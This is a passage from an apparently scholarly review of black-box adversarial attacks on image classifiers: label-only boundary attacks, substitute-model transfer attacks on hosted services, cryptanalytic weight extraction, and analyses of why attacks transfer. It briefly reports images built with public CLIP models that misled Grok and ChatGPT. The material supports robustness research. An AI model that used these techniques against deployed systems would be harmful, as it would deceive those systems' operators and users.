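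The attacker starts with an image of random pixels that the oracle labels differently from the original image. They shift it in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, they move the image slightly closer to the original. They check the label after each move and undo any move that brings back the original label. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways shifts should keep the wrong label, so the attacker adjusts the shift size to stay near that proportion. The search ends when even a tiny move towards the original brings back its label.

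The Boundary Attack wastes every query that returns the original label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those queries too. The attacker starts at a point on the boundary and sends a batch of slightly shifted copies of it, 100 at first. They add up the shifts that kept the wrong label and subtract those that didn't, to estimate the direction leading away from the original class. They take a step in that direction, then move back towards the original image by repeated halving until they reach the boundary again, usually at a closer point.

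Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers. The table shows the largest change to any pixel, as the median over 1,000 digits:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.788 | 0.235 | 0.298 |
| 5,000 | 0.700 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 20,000 | 0.243 | 0.136 | 0.175 |

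This measure disadvantages the Boundary Attack, which minimises the total squared change instead. By total squared change, the two attacks performed almost equally well at 20,000 queries, but HopSkipJump did much better at 1,000.

The attacks on Amazon and Google used a perturbation size of 0.3. With 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump needed a smaller perturbation for more than half of the digits, and for about half when it had to produce a chosen wrong class. Substitutes are much worse at producing a chosen class. An attacker using HopSkipJump also knows that each finished image works, because the oracle has already mislabelled it. But HopSkipJump needs new queries for every image, so a substitute trained on 9,600 labels uses fewer queries in total from the tenth image onwards.

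Brendel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both criticise transfer attacks for depending on training data. The objection is fair for attackers who train on their own large collection, but it overstates what the 2016 method requires, since 100 hand-drawn digits were enough. Brendel and colleagues make a stronger point when they write that nobody had yet shown the method to work on images more varied than digits. They ran their own attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on two models hosted by Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities.

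HopSkipJump depends much more than substitute training on unrestricted pixel values. After 1,000 queries, the version that minimises total squared change had a median distance (the square root of that total) of 2.46 from the original digit. Under the published settings, the next batch of shifts would have a length of 2.46/784, or about 0.003. That is roughly 0.0001 per pixel, compared with 0.004 for one grey level. If the service rounded its inputs to 256 levels, nearly all the shifted copies would be identical and the attacker would learn almost nothing from them. Larger shifts would avoid this but make the estimate less accurate.

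Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries that label-only attacks need. *ADBA* (2024) describes a method that compares two possible directions without locating the boundary exactly along either, and reports that the method clearly outperformed four earlier attacks on six ImageNet models.

### Recovering the weights themselves

A substitute imitates the oracle's answers, but its weights are different. Cryptographers have found that labels alone can, at least in principle, reveal the oracle's actual weights for one common type of network.

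In this type of network, each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then responds in proportion (ReLU). The boundary between two classes is therefore made of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary until it bends. Several bends caused by the same unit reveal its weights up to an unknown factor, which may be negative. To find the sign, they move away from the bend on both sides and compare how soon a unit in a later layer switches, which is usually sooner on the side where the first unit is active. They then repeat the process for the next layer.

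The experiments in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) had covered only networks with up to four hidden units. Carlini and colleagues then applied their own method to a network with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, and recovered the weights to high precision. This was not a complete attack on a hidden model, because they calculated the boundary's direction from the network's known weights instead of finding it through queries, and assumed at each layer that they had recovered the previous ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks if done naively. The network classified only 52% of test photographs correctly.

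Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, also found that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker rarely sees it switch. Finding a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and were trained on MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. Agreement on real digits could be lower, because the attack skipped units that noise almost never activates.

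This attack needs no representative images, but it requires knowledge of the oracle's exact architecture, very precise arithmetic and the freedom to send any numbers as input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove the need to know the architecture.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Ito and colleagues used about 5.3 billion for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. At Amazon's old price of $0.10 per 1,000 predictions, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $530,000, for a network with roughly 13,500 parameters. At the same price, labelling the training set for the best MetaMind substitute would have cost less than a dollar.

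## Why so few queries were enough

Recovering the weights of a small network from labels took billions of queries, yet 800 labels were enough to make Amazon's classifier mislabel 96% of altered digits. The attacker had a much easier goal, since a substitute only has to show roughly which changes to an image will fool the target. The hosted models were also easy to fool. And the queries may have added little, because adversarial images made for one digit classifier often fool others.

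### A rough direction is enough

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and it still works when many of the signs are wrong. Suppose the oracle is a linear model with two classes and weights wᵢ, and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε according to the signs of the substitute's weights. Each pixel with the correct sign lowers the oracle's score for the right class by ε|wᵢ|, and each pixel with the wrong sign raises it by the same amount. Let a be the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to pixels with the correct sign. The score then falls by

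ε × (2a − 1) × Σ|wᵢ|

A substitute that gets only half the signs of the oracle's weights right (a = 0.5) is no better than guessing, and its perturbation has no effect. At a = 0.6 the perturbation has a fifth of its full effect, so an ε of 0.3 lowers the score as much as an ε of 0.06 would with perfect knowledge of the signs. For 784 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.1, the score falls by 4.7, enough to flip an image that the oracle had labelled correctly with 99% confidence. In practice, clipping pixels to their valid range removes some of this effect.

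Rough signs also take far less information than exact weights. This matters because 800 labels carry at most 2,660 bits. If positive and negative signs are equally likely, a message that gets a share p of them right needs at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per sign. For p = 0.6 this is 0.029 bits, or about 230 bits for all 7,840 pixel weights. By the same formula, 2,660 bits could give at most about 83% of the signs. Labels are surely a less efficient message than this limit assumes, but the attacker also starts with 100 real digits, whose shapes already hint at which pixels count for which class.

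Papernot and colleagues make a similar point by comparing their attack with the recovery of exact parameters. They write that Tramèr's group made 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network, while they trained substitutes with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 labels. The two figures for Tramèr's group come from different experiments. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 108,200 is an average over several small networks, at 100 label queries per parameter. The 2,225-parameter network was used in a separate test, where the attacker received probabilities and made at most 11,125 queries. At 100 label queries per parameter, that network would have taken 222,500. The label-only attack also didn't recover exact parameters. It produced copies that gave the same label as the original on 99.16% of test inputs.

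Logistic regression allows a fairer comparison because Amazon hosted that type of model. Using only labels, Tramèr's group needed about 100 queries per parameter to train a copy that agreed with such a model on more than 99.9% of inputs. Their largest model, which classified 64-pixel images of digits, had 650 parameters and took 65,000 queries. At that rate, a logistic regression for MNIST's 784 pixels would take 785,000 queries, almost a thousand times the smallest budget used against Amazon. Most of the queries in a recovery attack therefore add precision that an adversarial image does not need. When probabilities were available, Tramèr's group copied the 64-pixel model perfectly with 650 queries to Amazon, which cost seven cents.

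### Inaccurate substitutes

A substitute can mislabel many images and still have the same gradient signs as the oracle. Suppose the oracle labels a two-pixel image A when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 0, and the substitute does so when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 0.5. The two models disagree about every image between these boundaries. But their weights are identical, so for a given label, the fast gradient sign method changes an image in the same way on both.

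This would explain why the least accurate traffic-sign substitute transferred as well as the better ones, and why the inaccurate trackpad substitute still fooled MetaMind's classifier most of the time. Conversely, Juuti and colleagues' randomly brightened digits led to high agreement but poor transfer.

In the larger comparison of nine designs, adversarial examples made with more accurate substitutes generally transferred better. Training improves both a substitute's accuracy and its gradients, so the two often rise together, even though the attack depends directly only on the gradients.

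### Logistic regression as a target

Tramèr's group confirmed that Amazon used multinomial logistic regression. They guessed the model type, solved for the parameters and checked that the copy's predictions matched Amazon's.

They also found that by default the service sorted each numeric input into bins and gave each bin its own weight. Papernot and colleagues kept the default settings, so their model probably used binned pixels and had more weights than the 7,850 of a plain logistic regression. The model was still simple because each pixel contributed separately to the score.

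Papernot and colleagues measured how well adversarial images transfer between models of the same type when the attacker makes no queries. They split 50,000 MNIST training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained a model of each type on each set. Then they altered the 10,000 test images using one model's gradient and counted how many of them the other models of the same type misclassified. At ε = 0.3, the rate was always over 94% between logistic regressions and at least 49% between deep networks. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers misclassified somewhat fewer of the images made with another model of their type.

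The attack on Amazon used the same ε and test images, and reached a misclassification rate of 96.19% with 800 queries. That is at most about two points above what a logistic regression achieved without querying its target. However, the attacker using logistic regression needed 10,000 labelled digits, while the attacker on Amazon needed only 100 unlabelled ones. The queries therefore greatly reduced the data collection required, but there is no sign that they made the attack on this kind of model stronger.

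Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, dispensed with the substitute as well. They used the average image of each digit class and changed a test image by

x′ = x − ε · sgn(mean of class i − mean of class j)

where i is the correct class and j is another one. This moves each pixel away from the average of its own class and towards the average of the other, and it requires no gradient from any model. At ε = 0.3 a linear model classified only 2% of the altered MNIST images correctly. A convolutional network still got 66% right.

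The table compares these results with the attacks on hosted services. All of them use ε = 0.3, and the best estimate of the number of MetaMind queries behind the 84.24% result is 9,600.

| Target | Where the pixel changes came from | Queries to the target | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's logistic regression | Logistic regression substitute | 800 | 96.19% |
| Local logistic regression | Logistic regression trained on other digits | 0 | over 94% |
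| Local linear model | Class averages | 0 | 98% |
| MetaMind's classifier | Network substitute | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| Local deep network | Network trained on other digits | 0 | at least 49% |
| Local convolutional network | Class averages | 0 | 34% |

For linear models, the easy target seems to explain nearly all of the result. Queries could matter more when the target is a network, but the rows come from different targets, and queries can't account for the whole gap between 49% and 84%. MetaMind's classifier also seems to have been easier to fool than the researchers' own network. Their network mislabelled 75.74% of the adversarial images at ε = 0.4, even though the substitute had the same architecture. MetaMind's mislabelled 84.24% at the smaller ε of 0.3, though the substitute's architecture could have matched its own only by chance. The researchers trained the MetaMind substitute for twice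 as many passes in each round, which may account for part of the difference.

Papernot and colleagues suspected that Google's undisclosed model was shallow too, and its 92% accuracy on MNIST fits that.

The type of target matters just as much when the source and target are different types of model. When Papernot and colleagues tested transfer across model types, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial images, depending on the source model. The deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. An ensemble that took a vote of the five models misclassified up to 44.14%, so combining models gave little protection. The lowest rates may be weak evidence about the targets, because the attack that used the decision tree as its source changed pixels by only about 1% on average, roughly a tenth as much as the others did.

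Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found a likely reason why decision trees are easy to fool. They examined random forests, collections of decision trees, trained to tell 8s from 9s. One tree labelled an image 8 if a particular pixel was above 0.002 and 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's label from 9 to 8. Training places thresholds at values found in the data, so a pixel that is nearly always blank for one class gets a threshold close to blank. An attack that slightly changes every pixel is then likely to cross a threshold, whether or not the substitute has learned where the thresholds are. This helps explain how images made with a poor copy of a tree could still fool it.

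### The gradient-sign test

Papernot and colleagues proposed their own explanation for why the images transfer. If the substitute and the oracle have the same cost-gradient signs at an image, the fast gradient sign method makes the same change for both. They therefore tested whether the two models' gradient signs are statistically related, using an oracle they trained locally so they could compute its gradient.

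They recorded the signs of both models at every pixel, for each image in a sample. For one pixel, let p be the share of images on which the substitute's sign is +1, q the same share for the oracle, and r the share on which both are +1. If the two models' signs are independent, r should be close to p × q. The test adds up the departures from this over all 784 pixels, for N images:

χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

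For a pixel with p = q = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the size of the MNIST test set, both signs would be +1 on about 2,500 images if they were independent. If they are both +1 on 3,000 images, the pixel adds 500² / 2,500 = 100 to the score.

The nine substitutes from the architecture comparison scored between 61,403 and 88,813, while a pair of random sign matrices scored 596. If the signs were independent, the probability of scores that high would be below 0.00001, so the researchers concluded that the signs are highly correlated.

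The scores are large mainly because there are so many images. Divided across 784 pixels, the scores are between 78 and 113 per pixel. If every pixel behaved like the one in the example, the two models' signs would agree on about 59% to 61% of images, compared with 50% by chance. This correlation is modest, but it is about the level of agreement that was sufficient at ε = 0.3 in the linear model calculation.

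The score is a poor measure of transfer in the researchers' own data. Design A, which shared the oracle's architecture, had the lowest score, 61,403, but the best transfer rate, 75.74%. Design G had the highest score and a transfer rate of 61.17%. Rejecting independence shows that the two sets of signs are related, but a stronger rejection does not mean the relation is more useful.

The formula also squares each departure, so the direction is lost. A pixel where both signs are +1 on only 2,000 images adds 100 as well, although the substitute usually has the wrong sign there. In principle, a substitute whose signs were mostly opposite to the oracle's could score as highly as a good one, even though its adversarial images would make the oracle more accurate.

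Anyone who repeats the test with p and q measured from the images should also expect a baseline of about 196 for independent random signs. The published baseline of 596 is close to the 588 that results from fixing p and q at one half.

In a second, more informative measurement, the same researchers plotted how often substitute A and the oracle had the same sign at each pixel. Random matrices agreed close to half the time at every pixel. The trained models agreed more often in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement increased as the substitute went through more rounds. When the researchers split the images by digit, the signs agreed on the pixels that matter for that digit. They report that substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels where the signs frequently matched, but they give no numbers for this.

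### Alignment as a cosine

Demontis and colleagues replaced the test of independence with a quantity that measures alignment directly. Near a given image, the oracle's loss changes by roughly the step multiplied by the oracle's gradient. If g is the oracle's gradient, ĝ is the substitute's, and the attacker takes a step of length ε along ĝ, the oracle's loss rises by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the oracle's gradient and the last term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the oracle's weights would step along g itself and get a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the best possible effect that the transferred step achieves.

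For example, suppose the oracle's gradient is (2, −1) and the substitute's is (1, −2). Both have length √5, and their cosine is 4/5. A step of length 0.1 along the oracle's own gradient raises the oracle's loss by about 0.22. The same step along the substitute's gradient raises it by about 0.18, which is 4/5 as much. For steps that use only the gradient's signs, this fraction is 2a − 1, as in the linear model, with the oracle's gradient in place of the linear model's weights.

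The formula separates two of the explanations. The length ‖g‖ measures how easy the target is to attack, whichever substitute the attacker uses, and the cosine measures how well the substitute matches the target. Demontis and colleagues tested both on the task of telling 8s from 9s, averaging over ten repetitions. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the substitutes on 5,900 different ones, without using labels from the targets. With each learning algorithm, they trained one strongly regularised (simpler) model and one weakly regularised model.

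Their results support both explanations. Simpler versions of a target had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Substitutes with higher cosines produced changes and success rates closer to those of a direct attack. Unlike the sign test, the cosine gives a measure that rises when transfer improves. An attacker can't measure it on a hosted model, but someone experimenting with a local oracle can, without running the attack.

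Simpler models made better substitutes on average, because their gradients change less when the training data changes. When the researchers cut the substitutes' training data to a fifth, or 1,180 digits, the simpler substitutes still transferred about as well. A substitute trained on few labels may therefore lose little by being simple. This fits the results at 800 queries, where logistic regression substitutes did better than neural networks against both Amazon and Google.

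### Many adversarial directions

An image also has more than one adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of pixels. For α = 0.2 that is 25 directions, and a step along each has a fifth of the effect of an equal step along the gradient. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, so random noise has much less effect.

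On two fully connected MNIST networks, with steps of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the source network, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Between convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the source and only 2 of them transferred, although random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time. A substitute therefore doesn't have to find one particular change, but the set of changes that work is much smaller for convolutional networks.

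The hosted attacks also had plenty of room for error because their steps were long. Tramèr and colleagues found that an image had to move an average of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to reach a network's decision boundary, and that the distance to a second network's boundary differed by only 0.32 on average. A step of length 5 overshoots both. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 before clipping. Transfer in the local tests collapsed at smaller values of ε because a step that is barely long enough has to be accurate, and the substitutes were not accurate.

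### What the models have in common

Two models' gradients could align because the models are similar or because they learned from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that similar data is the reason. It defines a non-robust feature as a pattern that helps predict the label across a dataset but that a small change to the image can reverse. Two models trained on the same kind of images tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features will affect both models.

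The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each training image was altered slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and was then labelled with that class. To a person, every altered image appears mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on these images got 43.7% of the original, correctly labelled test images right, where guessing gives 10%. The small changes must therefore have carried information about the classes.

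They then trained five other architectures on images altered in this way with a network called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that adversarial images from ResNet-50 fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, but a shared-feature explanation predicts this pattern.

The experiment also suggests what the queries do, because an attacker's training set likewise consists of altered images with labels taken from a model. When the oracle labels an altered 3 as an 8, the substitute learns which small changes change the oracle's label to 8, including changes a person would ignore. This is an inference, since Ilyas and colleagues did not train substitutes by querying.

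*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the role of the data more directly, in small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. When all the features in the data were correlated in one global pattern, separately trained models arranged them in the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. This would suggest that attacks transfer easily on MNIST, because neighbouring pixels in handwritten digits are strongly correlated, but results from such small models may not hold for image classifiers.

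Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which adversarial images don't transfer between models. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial images transferred between them. Then they added a marker to two central pixels, which had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model can't use this marker, because neither pixel predicts the digit on its own. The quadratic model can, because it can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. Both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not work on the other.

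Queries would matter in a case like this. A linear substitute would miss the marker whether it was trained independently or on any number of the oracle's labels, but a quadratic substitute could learn the marker from those labels and then attack the right two pixels. Copying the oracle therefore helps most when its decisions depend on features that other models of the same task don't learn, and ordinary digits seem to contain few such features.

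Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related networks, such as two sizes of DenseNet, and attributes it to the similar features they learn. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended more on the pair of models than on the attack or the target alone. A shared base network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. According to the same study, a low transfer rate may mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable source model. The deep network's low rates in the 2016 matrix therefore do not prove that it was robust.

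Attackers can now use public models instead of training a substitute. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images made using several public CLIP models, which are networks trained to match pictures with captions. These images also misled closed commercial systems. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both stated confidently that an original photograph and its altered version showed different people. An attacker may not need any training queries if a good public model for the same kind of image exists.

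### Where the cosine falls short

None of these results shows that gradient alignment fully explains transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to the adversarial image. This is nearly the definition of transfer, but it is a useful reminder that a gradient describes a model only near the original image, and a large ε can move the image outside that region.

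Adversarial inputs can transfer between networks even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of networks modelled on a fly's visual system, compared those models with six ordinary convolutional networks. The gradients of convolutional networks of the same size pointed in slightly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.08, but half of the adversarial inputs transferred between them when the changes had a fixed maximum size. This rate comes from only 24 outcomes, and *FlyHack* presents it as descriptive.

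A cosine over the whole image also counts pixels that hardly affect the model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticizes this for classifiers trained to resist attacks, whose gradients are close to zero at many pixels. The blank margins of MNIST digits may cause a similar problem, so it would help if a reproduction reported the cosine separately for the central pixels.

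### The missing control

The hosted experiments compare 800 queries with 2,000 and 6,400, but include no zero-query control. To measure what the queries contributed, Papernot and colleagues would have had to train the same kind of substitute on the 100 seed digits alone and attack the same hosted model at the same ε. An attacker can label the seeds by hand without any queries. A second control, which needs no training, would average the ten seeds of each class and shift images from one class average toward another.

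A third control would separate the value of more images from the value of the oracle's answers. The attacker would replace the 700 synthetic images in the smallest budget with 700 real digits, label them by hand, and train on the same total of 800. If adversarial examples from this substitute transferred as well as those from the queried one, the oracle's labels would only have saved the attacker from labeling by hand. If they transferred less well, the labels would have contained information specific to the oracle.

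The zero-query results suggest that the gap would be small against a logistic regression, but it would probably be larger against a network. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, a long run of gradient-guided queries led to much better transfer than 500 real digits alone or an equally long run of randomly brightened digits.

A fair comparison requires careful training of the seeds-only substitute, because the short training used in 2016 leaves it much weaker than it could be. Each version of the experiment also needs several runs. With a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs, ten runs per version would reduce the standard error of each average to about 2 points.

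## Repeating the attack on other models and harder images

Juuti and colleagues attacked digit classifiers of their own, with repeated runs and a random-noise control. The 2016 experiments had only one run per result and no such control. Juuti and colleagues trained ten oracles, each with two convolutional layers, on about 54,000 MNIST images each. The oracles averaged 98% accuracy on the test set. For the attack, they took 100 seed digits from images that the oracle had not trained on, trained the substitute as briefly as in the original attack, and ran ten augmentation rounds, which used 102,400 labels. Querying and training took four and a half minutes on average.

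### Digits, with a noise control

Juuti and colleagues then altered the seed digits by up to 64/255 per pixel, or about 0.25, in four ways. One of these, the momentum version, takes several steps and carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table gives means and standard deviations over the repeated runs.

| How they altered the digits | Transfer rate, any wrong class | Transfer rate, chosen class | Average length of the change |
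|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% ± 2.7 | 1.0% ± 0.4 | 10.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 24.4% ± 5.9 | 8.3% ± 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Iterated, 11 steps | 57.4% ± 7.1 | 12.2% ± 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Iterated with momentum, 11 steps | 40.6% ± 8.4 | 17.0% ± 4.3 | 8.5 |

Random noise fooled the oracle on 7.5% of the digits, so the size of the change alone could account for nearly a third of the one-step method's successes and about an eighth of the iterated method's. The noise was the longest of the four changes, so larger changes do not explain the gradient-based methods' higher success rates. The iterated method more than doubled the one-step method's success rate with a change of almost the same length. Momentum helped only when the attacker wanted a particular wrong digit.

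Juuti and colleagues' ε of 64/255 is comparable to 0.25 in the original experiments. They rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, and on that scale 64/255 would be only an eighth of the range. But changing all 784 pixels by 64/255 gives noise with a length of at most 0.251 × √784 = 7.0, and their noise had a length of 10.3. They must have changed pixels by up to 128/255 on the new scale, which is a quarter of the range.

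They measured transfer on the 100 seed digits, whereas Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test images. With 100 digits, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the noise and 4.3 points for the one-step method, which explains all of the spread in the first row and about half of the variance in the second. The substitute had also trained on these digits, which may have made its gradients more reliable on them than on new ones.

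### How steeply the rate depends on epsilon

The one-step rate of 24.4% is close to the 22.35% that Papernot and colleagues measured on their local oracle at ε = 0.25, so its gap from the 84.24% they reported for MetaMind does not necessarily mean that the replication failed. The local oracle's rate rose to 75.74% at ε = 0.4, an average of 3.6 points for every 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels) added to ε.

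The linear model from the previous section suggests why the curve is so steep. The label changes once the fall in the oracle's score exceeds the image's margin, the amount by which the score clears the boundary. Each image therefore has a critical ε, where a is again the share of the oracle's weight on pixels with the correct sign:

critical ε = margin / ((2a − 1) × Σ|wᵢ|)

Suppose an image has a margin of 4, and the 784 weights average 0.1 in absolute value and total 78.4. Flipping the image takes an ε of 0.26 with a substitute that has a = 0.6, and 0.13 with one that has a = 0.7. The transfer rate at a given ε is the share of images whose critical value, the ε needed to flip them, lies below it. If many images have critical values between 0.25 and 0.4, a small change in ε within that range changes the transfer rate substantially. A better substitute lowers all the critical values, which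 shifts the curve of transfer rate against ε to the left.

The choice of oracle affects transfer as much as ε does. When Juuti and colleagues compared five digit classifiers, transfer varied widely even among pairs in which the oracle and substitute had the same design. The table shows the average rates for those pairs, using the iterated method at ε = 64/255.

| Design of both oracle and substitute | Transfer rate |
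|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.4% |
| One hidden layer, no convolutions | 64.6% |
| One convolutional layer | 78.4% |
| Two convolutional layers | 36.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 15.5% |

The logistic regression, the type of model that Amazon hosted, mislabelled almost everything even at this smaller ε. The network with three convolutional layers mislabelled 15.5%, only about twice the rate that noise produced on the two-layer design. The attack's apparent strength at a given ε therefore depends heavily on the classifier.

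### Traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues also repeated the attack on German traffic signs. Their oracle was trained on 36,629 photographs and had 95% accuracy. They started from ten photographs of each of the 43 signs and used about 110,000 labels, three times the number of photographs in the oracle's training set. With the original training settings, the substitute agreed with the oracle on only 16.9% of test photographs. Papernot and colleagues had reported accuracies between 60% and 71% for their traffic-sign substitutes.

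Several differences could explain the gap. Juuti and colleagues used fewer seeds and averaged the agreement over the 43 types of sign, so rare types counted as much as common ones. The collection also contains up to 30 successive photographs of each physical sign, taken as a car approached it. Juuti and colleagues made sure that no physical sign appeared in both the seeds and the test photographs, and they write that the original experiments did not. The earlier substitutes may therefore have scored well partly by recognising signs that had appeared in the seeds.

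Low agreement did not prevent transfer:

| Way of training the substitute | Labels | Agreement | Transfer rate, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 430 seeds only | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Original method | about 110,000 | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Original step, tuned training | about 110,000 | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Random target classes, larger steps | about 110,000 | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random recolouring, no gradient | about 110,000 | 62.5% | 27.5% |

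The last row had the highest agreement with the oracle but the lowest transfer rate of the four large runs, so an attacker who chose a substitute by agreement would have chosen the worst of the four for making adversarial images. In another comparison, the recolouring attack transferred to a chosen class only about 10% of the time.

The rates for any wrong class are harder to interpret. The rate was 91% with five labelled photographs per sign and 100% with the full budget, but the substitute behind the 91% rate agreed with the oracle on only about 18% of photographs. A substitute this poor probably did not locate the boundaries well, and a classifier with 43 similar-looking classes may be easy to disturb with any change of this size. Juuti and colleagues published no noise control for traffic signs, so we can't tell whether the errors came from what the substitute learned or just from the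 size of the change. The chosen-class rates are better evidence, because undirected errors would rarely land on one particular sign out of 42.

### Clothing and colour photographs

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) repeated the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 100 seeds, 102,400 labels and a substitute with the oracle's architecture. Their step follows the loss gradient towards the substitute's boundary. For comparison, they made queries by random recolouring, the gradient-free method that Juuti and colleagues had tried. They measured transfer rates with the iterated method at ε = 64/255 and averaged them over three runs.

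| Images | Oracle's accuracy | Way of making queries | Agreement | Transfer rate, any wrong class | Transfer rate, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | Gradient step | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST | 98.5% | Random recolouring | 83.4% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | Gradient step | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | Random recolouring | 72.8% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
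| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | Gradient step | 24.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | Random recolouring | 30.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

The digit results are close to those of Juuti and colleagues, who used a different oracle and training settings and found rates of 57.4% for any wrong class and 12.2% for a chosen one. In a separate set of runs on digits, agreement rose from 72% with the seeds alone to 90% after 800 labels and 96% after 102,400.

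On clothing, the substitute agreed with the oracle less often than on digits, but its adversarial images transferred much more often. On colour photographs the method failed, and random recolouring beat the gradient step on all three measures. The oracle's label changed on 43.7% of images. If those labels had spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 5% of images would have landed in any given class, but the attack produced its chosen class on only 2.3%. The 2.3% comes from a separate set of altered images, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the substitute could control which label the oracle gave.

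Moshruba and Parsa count an image as a success only if the oracle's label changes, so the oracle's mistakes on clean images do not inflate their rates. But they did not test random noise, and an 80% accurate classifier may change its label under many perturbations this large. Two details would also affect a reproduction. They rescaled the photographs to the range −1 to 1, so if they applied ε on that scale, it is an eighth of the range. Their MNIST queries could contain values down to −1, which is darker than black and cannot be stored in an image file.

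They also attacked spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. These networks turn each pixel into a random train of pulses, so the same image can receive different labels. On MNIST, this randomness cut the transfer rate for any wrong class from 52.7% to 24.5%. An attacker who sent every image five times and kept the most common label raised it to 63.6%, though some of that comes from the oracle's own random label changes. The chosen-class rate rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary network. The repeated queries counted towards the budget, so this attacker could label at most 20,480 different images.

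Bhagoji and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 without training on the oracle's answers. They made adversarial images on one residual network (a deep design whose layers add small corrections to their input) and sent them to a smaller one. Both networks had over 92% accuracy. They report that transfer did much worse than their own per-image attack, which succeeded on 86.0% of images with 6,144 queries each at an ε of 8/255, an eighth of the ε that Moshruba and Parsa quote. An iterated version with grouped pixels succeeded on 99.0% with 7,680 queries each.

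The gradient-step substitute in the table above still needs fewer queries over a large batch, but it fails on more than half of the photographs.

Some per-image attacks need many more queries. Bhagoji and colleagues compare theirs with ZOO, an attack by Pin-Yu Chen's group that also estimates gradients from probabilities. ZOO reached similar success rates but took about 1.5 million queries for an MNIST digit and 510,000 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. With the queries ZOO used on one digit, an attacker could train 156 substitutes on 9,600 labels each.

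### Copying accuracy is a different test

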